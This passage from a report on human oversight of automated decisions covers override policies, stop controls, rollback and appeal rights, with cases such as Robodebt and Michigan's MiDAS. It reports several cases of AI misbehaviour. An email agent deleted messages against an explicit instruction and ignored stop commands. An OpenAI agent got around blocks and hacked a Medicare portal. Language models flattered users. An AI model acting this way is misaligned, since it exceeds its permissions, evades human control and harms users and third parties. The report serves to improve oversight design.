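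Both studies are good reasons to check overrides, but penalising all overrides also deters the justified ones. A manager in Allegheny County who only counted overrides would not have seen that some of them corrected faulty scores. Under NaviHealth's target, an extra week for a patient who needed antibiotics through a drip counted the same as an extra week for someone who could have gone home.

The benefits office could set a narrower limit on overrides. It could let the reviewer override a recommendation whenever she has evidence the system lacked, such as a payslip, but ask a colleague to check overrides that rest only on her impression of the claimant. It could also compare her overrides across groups of claimants. Her acceptances need the same scrutiny, since she might question recommendations carefully for claimants she likes and simply accept them for the rest.

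An organisation can also reasonably ask a reviewer to explain why a case is exceptional, as long as her answer can change the outcome. One naviHealth training document covered how coordinators should respond if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to point out that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people across the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company told STAT that the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Coordinators said it glossed over the differences between patients.

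### Equal reasons and protection from reprisal

The benefits office could ask the reviewer for one line of justification whatever she decides. She would name the document that shows whether the claimant has moved abroad, both when she stops a payment and when she continues it. Accepting the system's recommendation would then no longer be easier than rejecting it, as it is at the Home Office. The requirement would add time to every case, and a tired reviewer could paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for a particular document and its date would make that harder than asking for "reasons".

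Her appraisal should not depend on how often she overrides recommendations. A minimum number of overrides would be as harmful as a maximum, because she could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations. UnitedHealth agreed to give the plaintiffs documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. A similar principle for coordinators would be hard to reconcile with a 1% target. If a decision turns out badly, the office should ask what the reviewer knew at the time and whether she examined it properly. It should apply the same test when she accepted the recommendation. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to give overseers authority and "necessary support", but it does not specify this kind of protection.

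Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that people need authority to "push the red button" without penalty, because otherwise nobody will push it. This is an opinion, but dangerous industries have long experience with this kind of authority.

### The right to stop work

Many companies in oil, construction and manufacturing give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Transocean, which operated the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, gave its crew this right. In April 2010 the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and 11 people died. In a safety survey Transocean had commissioned a few weeks earlier, 46% of crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the US national commission that investigated the disaster. The reviewers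 still considered the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management.

Fear cannot explain the whole disaster. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them about the well, and people who don't recognise a danger have no reason to stop work. But the survey shows that giving everyone a right does not make everyone feel safe using it. US regulators later required offshore companies to grant stop-work authority "without fear of reprisal". The rule forbids punishment, but a worker may still worry about delaying an expensive job or annoying her colleagues.

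On Toyota's assembly lines, workers pull a cord when they notice a problem. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem in time. Pulling the cord is an ordinary part of the job, and the worker does not have to decide alone whether to halt production.

According to STAT, Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth division in charge of naviHealth, admired Toyota's methods, which let a worker pull a cord to bring someone to look at a problem. Yet former staff described a process that moved patients towards a discharge date, and said they had to interrupt it to get anyone more care. When an employee repeatedly tried to do this, managers looked for the problem in the employee, asking whether more training was needed.

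The benefits office could adapt the cord by giving the reviewer a button to press when she doubts a recommendation. Pressing it would keep the payment running and bring a colleague to look at the case within a day. She would no longer have to choose between approving the recommendation despite her doubts and taking sole responsibility for rejecting it.

### Colleagues and developers

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people as well as the relationship between one person and a machine. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that professionals produce expertise by working with others rather than simply carrying it with them. If so, a reviewer's ability to recognise and challenge a wrong recommendation depends partly on whom she can talk to.

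Banks considers how professionals who use an AI system relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect. She expects AI to weaken the relationships among the professionals. A confident score or a fluent answer can make a reviewer feel no need to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements on average 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Someone who grows used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to accept.

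Reviewers need relationships with developers because a reviewer who can only correct single cases will keep meeting the same error. Pakarinen and Huising describe professionals who help to select and repair data, monitor models alongside technical staff, and fill the gaps between a technology and their own field. In the benefits office, the reviewer who noticed the problem with part-time jobs could meet the system's developers every month. She would bring the cases, and they would have to tell her what they had changed or why they had changed nothing, because she may stop reporting problems if she gets no answer.

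Banks's essay proposes a theory but does not test it. Relationships can also suppress disagreement. NaviHealth's coordinators had frequent contact with their supervisors, and a Polish clerk whose manager prohibited overrides was not isolated. The benefits reviewer gains most from colleagues who do not write her appraisal and have no stake in whether she agrees with the system.

### A say in how the job works

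Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They worked in groups of three, with two groups from computer science and two from psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. They then discussed what they needed and designed their own screens on paper.

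Most of the people checking the AI's marking began by marking every test again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. Later they proposed checking only certain tests, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers, and those where losing a point would make a student fail.

Disagreeing with the AI also felt different depending on whether it hurt or helped students. One participant looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away. Another in the same group tried to stop students from failing because of an AI error and had a more positive experience. A benefits reviewer might similarly find it easier to restore a payment than to end one, so an office that wants both kinds of error corrected should expect its reviewers to find more payments that were wrongly stopped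 than payments that were wrongly made.

Faas and colleagues combined these results with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They derived 12 points for designers to consider, several of which concern a reviewer's freedom to disagree. She should understand what the organisation expects of her, have some choice over which cases she examines and when, and see what her interventions change. She should also be able to discuss difficult cases with other reviewers.

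The workshops produced ideas but did not measure whether any of them helped people catch more errors. The participants were aged 20 to 32, and none risked a job by disagreeing with the AI. Markus Langer, who co-wrote the study, also worked on both frameworks for effective oversight described earlier, so the study does not confirm them independently.

Reviewers in different jobs need their own say because a design that suits one job may not suit another. Two groups, for example, left out an "accept" button for individual tests so that people would not feel obliged to mark each one again. Without it, a reviewer acts only when she disagrees. This may suit a teacher who can correct a mark next week, but in the benefits office payments would stop unless the reviewer objected, and an unread file would look the same as one she had checked and approved.

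## The technical means to stop, change or reverse an action

Suppose nobody at the benefits office minds when the reviewer objects. She opens the file of the man with the payslip and presses the override button, and her screen shows that his payment will continue. But another program has already sent the bank tonight's list of stopped payments, and a third is printing his letter. Whether he gets his money depends on whether the override reaches those programs in time and how they handle it.

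### What has to follow an objection

A reviewer needs a control she can reach when a problem appears. If only the IT department can halt a payment run and the department closes at five, a reviewer who finds an error at six can't stop the payments. Her command must also take effect in the program that causes the harm. An override that changes her records but not the payment file is useless, as was the discretion of the Australian officials whose software cancelled payments anyway.

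The system then has to stop in a safe state. If the payment run halts partway, 400 claimants may have their money and 600 may not, and restarting it from the beginning could pay the 400 twice. The reviewer also needs to be able to block the one decision she objects to without holding up the other 999. If the man's payment has already stopped, someone must be able to restore it, preferably before his rent is due.

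### An agent that a phone could not stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026), but it deleted more than 200 of them. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, the desktop computer it was running on. She later told the agent that it stopped only when she killed "all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

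These accounts all rest on Yue's own posts, and they differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted her entire inbox, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to "hundreds" of emails. The accounts agree that she couldn't stop it remotely.

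The agent did not obey the commands Yue sent from her phone. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the agent following an instruction, but she could apparently do that only at the Mac mini. A useful stop control would cut the agent off from outside and work from whatever device the user has with her.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suspected that her real inbox was too large for it. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory, and the software compresses that text when the memory fills up. Her instruction to wait apparently disappeared during compression. The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, but that promise gives little protection if the software can lose it in the same way.

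### The timing condition

A person can prevent harm by stopping a system only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to act < time until the harm is irreversible

where the clock starts when the harmful action does.

Suppose an agent deletes 200 files a minute. Its user notices after 30 seconds, takes another 15 to decide what to do, and presses a stop button that takes 5 seconds to work. The agent stops after 50 seconds, having deleted about 167 files. If deletion is final, she has saved only the remaining files. If the software keeps deleted files for 24 hours, she has until the next day to restore them all.

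A stop button that worked instantly would have saved only about 17 more files, while noticing the problem after 10 seconds would have saved 67. The copies kept for 24 hours are better than either, but they expire too soon if the agent deletes 5,000 files on Friday evening and the user doesn't come back until Monday morning.

The 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian shows how little time a late warning can leave. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timings from the official investigation. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying them as another vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before, about the time a person takes to react. She could have noticed the pedestrian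 sooner by watching the road, but the warning came too late for anyone to rely on it. Warning drivers as soon as the software is unsure what it has detected would give them more time but also cause more false alarms.

### A breach that nobody noticed

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page.

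SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the portal holds aggregate figures on healthcare use and that the government did not believe the agent had reached personal information. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that it had found no evidence of deleted data in its review.

OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. It was reviewing past runs after discovering that its agents had hacked another technology firm, Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. A stop button was useless because nobody knew there was anything to stop, and the agent had presumably finished long before.

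OpenAI could restrain its own agents, but only the Australian authorities could fix the weakness in the portal. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The agency opened the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox it uses for tip-offs from the public, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Anyone else who had found the weakness could have used it in the meantime.

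OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring, which raises an alarm if a model makes unauthorised contact with the internet during tests. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that this helped OpenAI tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which is far better than 12 weeks. But an agent can read files in seconds, so to stop it, the alarm has to reach someone much sooner than that or halt the agent automatically.

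### How far a person's input can change the result

Someone who can stop a system may have no other influence on what it does. Chiodo and colleagues classify human-in-the-loop arrangements by how far the person's input can change the computation. They treat the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a mathematical model of a program that can send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer.

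They call a question a "real query" if different answers can lead to different results, not counting the option of halting the machine with no result.

| Arrangement | Real queries | Example: a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects a single route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the very end | The driver picks one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver helps to decide when to travel, what kind of route to take and how often to stop |

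In trivial monitoring, the machine's result does not depend on the person. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program makes one query and returns the answer as its result. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can make repeated queries and do further work with each answer.

This classification can expose oversight that keeps people busy but gives them little influence. If an agent asks for 40 approvals and the user can only say yes or end the task, she is a trivial monitor, however carefully she reads. She would have a say in the result if she could reply "archive these instead" and the agent acted on it.

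Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, partly because people learn something about what the machine is doing from each question. They acknowledge that long exchanges can tire people and that many small inputs may barely change the output. Such exchanges also make it harder to work out whose input led to a bad result, which matters to anyone who may be blamed.

The class is a poor guide to how much a person's influence matters. When the benefits reviewer refuses a recommendation to stop a payment, the payment continues, which is all the claimant needs. She is a trivial monitor if the system's only possible output is a stopped payment, because her refusal then counts as halting it with no output, but the same click is an endpoint action if the output is "stop or continue". Chiodo and colleagues still call the power to halt a machine a crucial safety role.

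Their formal model also does not represent time. The person answers instantly, and an emergency stop "halts immediately with no output". The model therefore omits the 50 seconds in which files disappear, any harm a system does before it finishes, and any means of undoing that harm. Chiodo and colleagues cover late warnings and short reaction times in a separate list of ways that oversight fails. If the Uber car had warned its driver a few seconds earlier, the pedestrian might have survived, but the arrangement would still have belonged to the same class.

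### Limits set in advance

Organisations can limit a system before it acts, intervene while it is acting, or repair the results afterwards. The table compares some of these controls using the example of the agent that deletes 200 files a minute. Unless otherwise noted, the user takes the same 50 seconds to stop the agent.

| Control | Files deleted | Files lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button only | 167 | 167 |
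| Pause first, decide afterwards | 117 | 117 |
| No more than 20 deletions a minute | 17 | 17 |
| Approval needed after 25 deletions | 25 | 25, if she then refuses |
| Copies kept for 24 hours | 167 | None, if she restores them in time |
| No permission to delete | None | None |

Removing a permission works best here because it doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem. Yue's agent only needed to read her emails to suggest which ones to delete. If its connection had allowed reading but not deleting, it could have lost her instruction without doing any harm. But an agent that can't delete emails can't tidy the inbox either, so users may widen its permissions as soon as the limits become inconvenient.

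*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that limits set in advance can be the only workable control when a system is too fast for people or human involvement costs too much. Nobody can supervise each movement of an engine's fuel pump, so engineers build the limits into it. They can remove human supervision altogether only if they define every relevant situation in which the limits must apply. This is possible for a pump, but much harder for an agent that can use any website.

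A limit must also hold when an agent tries to get round it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the OpenAI agent "found a way around" the blocks it met (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI could have set its own limit by restricting which websites the agent could reach, using software that the agent could not change.

Spending limits reduce the damage from actions that an organisation allows. A limit of £50 per purchase needs a daily total as well, since an agent could otherwise buy a hundred things for £49 each. The benefits office could limit stopped payments in the same way. If a person had to confirm before the system stopped more than 50 payments in a night, a fault that flagged every claimant in the city would affect only 50 of them before that check.

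In a staged release, the office would use the system on a few claimants before extending it to everyone. The stages must be large enough to reveal errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, there is about a 20% chance that the first 30 contain no errors, but less than a 1% chance that the first 100 contain none. The early cases also have to resemble the later ones. Yue's weeks with a test inbox were a kind of staged release, but the test inbox was apparently too small to cause the fault.

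### Pausing, redirecting and taking over

A user who can pause an agent and resume it without losing work can act before she is sure something is wrong. She can pause it after 30 seconds and then think for 15 seconds while the agent does nothing, which saves about 50 files. If the only control is a stop button that ruins an hour's work, she has good reason to hesitate.

Gaube and colleagues list other kinds of intervention, including correcting an output, flagging a case and passing a decision to someone else. These require different amounts of knowledge. A reviewer must work out the right figure to correct a claimant's income, but she can flag the case if she only sees that the figure looks wrong. Chiodo and colleagues found that the standard designs they examined let people correct a machine's output but not abandon the task. Such designs require someone who could do the task as well as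 the machine, and exclude people who can only recognise a mistake.

Redirecting an agent means giving it a new instruction partway through a task. This is most useful early in a long task, because later steps build on earlier ones. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer quoted by Goldman, warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, it gets the first five steps right about 77% of the time, but all 20 only about 36% of the time. Checking after five steps would let a caseworker correct a wrong income figure before the agent used it in a letter. But redirection only works if the agent follows the new instruction, so the caseworker still needs a separate way to stop it.

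Taking over requires the most from the person because she has to know what the system has done and what remains. A caseworker who takes over a half-written letter can spend ten minutes reading the file. A driver who takes the wheel at speed does not have that time, so the time allowed for her decision has to include the time she needs to understand the situation.

### Undoing what has been done

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, for example by restoring deleted files or cancelling a batch of changes. It gives people more time to intervene, but someone has to set it up in advance. The software must keep a copy of the earlier state and a record of every change, and the agent must not have permission to delete either.

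Restoring a whole database from a backup can erase correct changes along with wrong ones. Suppose an agent wrongly changes 300 claimants' records on Monday and staff correct 40 other records on Tuesday. If the office restores Monday morning's backup, it loses those 40 corrections. To keep them, the office needs to be able to reverse the agent's changes one by one, which becomes harder once other decisions rely on those changes.

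Some harm remains even after a perfect rollback. The office can resume a family's payments and send the money it owes them, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. It also can't make someone forget an email they have read, and OpenAI could not undo its agent's reading of Medicare's files by deleting its own copies. It is therefore more important to stop, delay or limit an action in advance when it would disclose information or leave someone without money than when it would only change a record.

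### When no one responds

A system that asks for approval needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers, because the reviewer may be ill or asleep. The benefits office could let payments stop, keep them running, or pass the cases to someone else.

Continuing the payments is not obviously better. Suppose each of the 1,000 payments is £100 a week, and 50 of the recommendations to stop them are wrong. If the reviewer is away for a week and the payments continue, the office pays £95,000 to people who no longer qualify. If the payments stop, 50 eligible families lose £5,000 between them. Continuing is therefore better only if wrongly withholding £100 is more than 19 times as bad as wrongly paying it. That may be true for a family about to lose its whole income but probably isn't for someone losing a small supplement, so the office could use different rules for the two.

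Continuing payments also gives the office a reason to replace the missing reviewer, because each week without one costs it money. If payments stop, the claimants bear the cost and the office may hardly notice. This is an argument for continuing to pay even when the calculation comes out slightly against it.

An agent working overnight could take steps that are easy to reverse and hold the rest until morning. Its requests for approval should expire, because a caseworker who approves a three-day-old request to stop a payment may not know that the claimant has since sent in a payslip.

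### When stopping is dangerous

A self-driving car that halts in the middle lane of a motorway may cause the crash its passenger wanted to prevent. An agent that stops while moving claimants' records to a new database may leave both databases incomplete. Goldman describes a large retailer whose AI agents investigate possible cyberattacks so that analysts don't face thousands of warnings. Such agents may mistakenly block legitimate customers or let an attacker in. Switching them off would prevent those blocks but return the warnings to the analysts, who could then miss a real attack.

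Designers can make a stop safer by letting the system finish its current step or reverse any step it has left unfinished, though this usually takes longer. If the file-deleting agent had to finish a batch of 100 files before it stopped, the command could take up to 30 seconds to work instead of 5, and the user could lose 250 files instead of 167. For some systems it makes sense to provide both an orderly stop and an immediate one. The user has to know beforehand which to use, since she can't work that out in 15 seconds while the agent is deleting her files.

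## Objection and appeal by the people affected

The man with the payslip cannot override the recommendation to stop his payment. If the reviewer approves it and nobody else in the office notices the mistake, only he can get it corrected. To do that, he has to know that the office has made a decision about him. He also needs to know that an AI system took part, because otherwise he may assume that an official read his payslip and disbelieved it. The EDPS warns that people are not always aware of automated decisions about them.

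He then needs a reason specific enough to dispute. If he is told "we have no record of wages in this country since March", he knows to send the payslip, but "you no longer meet the residence conditions" gives him little to answer. He also needs time to object, and perhaps money for travel or advice. His objection must reach someone who can restore the payment, and he has to pay his rent while he waits.

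As an invented example, suppose an office wrongly stops payments to 50 families. Of these, 40 learn of the decision in time, 30 of those get a reason they can answer, 15 of those appeal, and 12 win. The office has then corrected about a quarter of its mistakes. If it looked only at its appeals, it would see that 12 of these 15 families won, a success rate of 80%, and miss the 35 that never appealed.

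### Rights to contest and to an explanation

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention in a solely automated decision, and the right to contest it, if the decision rests on a contract or their consent. A benefits office would normally rely instead on a law that authorises its decisions, and the safeguards in such laws can differ between countries.

The right to human intervention is of little use if the official who handles the objection only runs the system again and ignores the new evidence. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request under Article 22 and can take two more if the request is complex. The article does not require it to suspend the decision in the meantime, so a claimant could lose his home before his objection succeeds.

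If a person genuinely reviewed a benefits claim from the start, the claimant cannot use Article 22 and depends on the ordinary appeal rules for benefits. The claimant may lose nothing if those rules are good, but a job applicant or a bank customer may have no comparable appeal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human helped make. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, affected people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

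The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so AlgoSoc argues that it merely fills gaps left by the GDPR. It also does not entitle people to a new decision, so a claimant could receive a clear explanation of a mistake and still need another law to make the office correct it.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026 and that only certain parts are postponed. Article 86 is not among the postponed parts, but the rules that define high-risk systems are. A deployer could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, in which case the right would not apply to any system before then.

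### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how the agency had reached its result. An Austrian court made a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor properly justifying why it could not.

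She still had no adequate explanation, so she went to court again to enforce the ruling. That court asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also enable people to challenge the decision.

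Giving people the algorithm is not enough, because a page of formulas is neither concise nor intelligible to most of them. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits office might tell the man that the system would not have recommended stopping his payment if it had found any wages since March, so he would know which fact to prove. This kind of explanation works less well when a model combines hundreds of factors, because many different changes could have changed the result and the office has to choose which to mention.

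A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Companies therefore can't refuse access just by calling their method secret, but the person seeking the information has to go through another step. Few people would go to court twice over a €10 contract, so most customers in her position will benefit from the ruling only if companies follow it without being sued.

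### Michigan's fraud accusations

The two public schemes described here used simpler automation than modern AI. Their failures are still relevant because letters, deadlines, appeal queues and officials' powers can fail in the same way whatever technology produces the decision. AI could make some of these problems worse because its reasons may be harder to state and its errors harder to group.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system automatically decided whether people had committed fraud, checking both new claims and up to six years of earlier ones. Michigan Public (2017) reported that people accused of fraud faced penalties, lost tax refunds and had money taken from their wages.

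The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people accused of fraud enough notice to appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The audit also concluded that the agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17 (2016)). People who did not know why they were accused could hardly collect evidence to defend themselves.

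Those who did appeal had to wait for a judge. The backlog, which included other disputes with the agency, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Fraud hearings were supposed to take place in person, and a lawyer told FOX 17 that people took time off work to attend, only for the case to be dismissed. Even a successful appeal could therefore cost someone a day's pay.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. In early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that made its new practices binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency also reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, which concerned 49,910 people.

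Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases from that period, while another 62,784 had led to penalties that nobody appealed, according to WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017). The agency reversed about 44,000 (70%) of these unappealed cases, including 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone.

Staff had played some part in the other cases, but many of those findings were wrong too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the findings it had reviewed so far that year. The staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 47.5% does not measure how much they helped.

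Michigan eventually refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people. In February 2019 it was still looking for about 500 others, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (State of Michigan, 2019).

### Robodebt ignored the appeals it lost

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, described earlier as a case of rubber-stamping, the decisive failure came after people had won their appeals. The scheme relied on income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging spread those earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. People in her position then had to show, often years later, when they had earned the money.

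Many people could not complete the early step of answering the letters. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not reply because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The agency was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the vulnerability markers on their files often lapsed. In some cases the agency passed the debts to private collectors.

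Others appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn the debts. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In all, the tribunal rejected averaging for at least part of a debt in 424 cases, according to a minister's account of the royal commission's findings in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

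The government neither appealed these decisions nor applied them to anyone else. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By accepting each defeat, the department kept the reasoning private and continued to use averaging. The claimants could get their own results changed, but they did not reach anyone able or willing to stop the scheme.

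Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show that the scheme began 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. Roughly four in five reviews therefore began after the scheme's probable illegality had, according to the royal commission, become apparent. If the government had acted on Carney's first decisions, it could have spared most of those people a review.

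The minister put the number of victims at 433,000, The New Daily (2023) reported. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, but it did not end until mid-2020. That year the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims, according to The New Daily.

### How many people appeal

US health insurers publish some of the best figures on how often people use a right of appeal, but the figures cover denials of every kind and don't show which ones involved AI. KFF, a health research organisation, analysed insurers' reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

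The marketplace in the table is HealthCare.gov, where people buy their own insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for older and disabled people, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes. Prior authorization means asking the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

| Type of denial | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that overturned the denial |
|---|---|---|
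| Marketplace, claims after treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| Marketplace, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 43% |

The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be real. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment.

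People had reasons not to appeal. Insurers denied many marketplace claims for administrative reasons, such as duplication, and some patients may have agreed with the insurer or owed nothing. But others did not know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they could legally appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Marketplace customers took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld on appeal.

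### What a high success rate leaves open

Unless the people who appealed were typical of those who did not, we cannot conclude from the 80.7% that about four in five Medicare Advantage denials were wrong.

Suppose every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Then 9.3% of all denials were both appealed and wrong (0.115 × 0.807). The appeal results don't show how many of the 88.5% that nobody appealed were wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.3% (if none were) to 97.8% (if all were).

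People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the denials nobody appealed contain fewer errors. A doctor who knows the rules may appeal only the denials she expects to overturn. But illness, poor English or a lack of time can stop people from appealing, and none of these makes a denial more likely to be right. The people least able to appeal might even face more errors, for example because their records are incomplete.

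An insurer may overturn a denial that was correct on the evidence it first had. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. The gap could reflect differences in the original decisions, the appeals or both.

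A low success rate isn't conclusive either, because the official who hears the appeal may defer to the same faulty score. To estimate errors among people who did not appeal, someone has to examine their cases, as Michigan eventually did. Judges there had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds. Extrapolating from those appeals would have put the error rate among the other findings at about 92%. The later review reversed 70% of them, which was a lower rate but still an alarming one.

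### What makes appeals work better

A useful notice tells the person affected what the office has decided, which facts it relied on, what part the AI system played, and how and by when they can object. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated decisions publicly in plain language and provide a clear path to review. It also recommended making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who can find faults that a claimant could not find from a single letter. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

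Free help matters most to people who can't write a good objection themselves. An adviser who sees many clients may also notice that they share a problem that each of them had put down to bad luck. The royal commission asked the government to consider the public-interest role of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. KFF suggests that AI tools may help patients with appeals, although a well-written letter will not help much without the medical record that would settle the case.

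Some appeals could proceed without further effort from the person. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace have no such rule. A government inspector cited by KFF suggested that expecting outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to review the first appeal more carefully, which could help explain why they overturn more denials. The benefits office could likewise send every rejected objection to an official outside the team that made the decision.

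**Suspending the decision** protects people while they wait. The royal commission recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it. Suspension would let the man in the benefits office keep receiving his payment until someone has read the payslip. But people who no longer qualify could appeal to gain time, and would owe more if they lost. Deciding appeals quickly limits both problems, whereas a queue like Michigan's would make them worse.

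People can also complain as a group. Someone with a disputed debt of a few hundred dollars has little reason to hire a lawyer, but thousands of people can share one. David Blanchard, a lawyer in the Michigan lawsuit, expected the settlement to bring reversals for more than 35,000 people, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Group complaints are easiest when a scheme applies the same rule to everyone. Victims of an AI system may each receive a different explanation and never realise they share a problem, so they may need an adviser, a regulator or a journalist to connect their cases.

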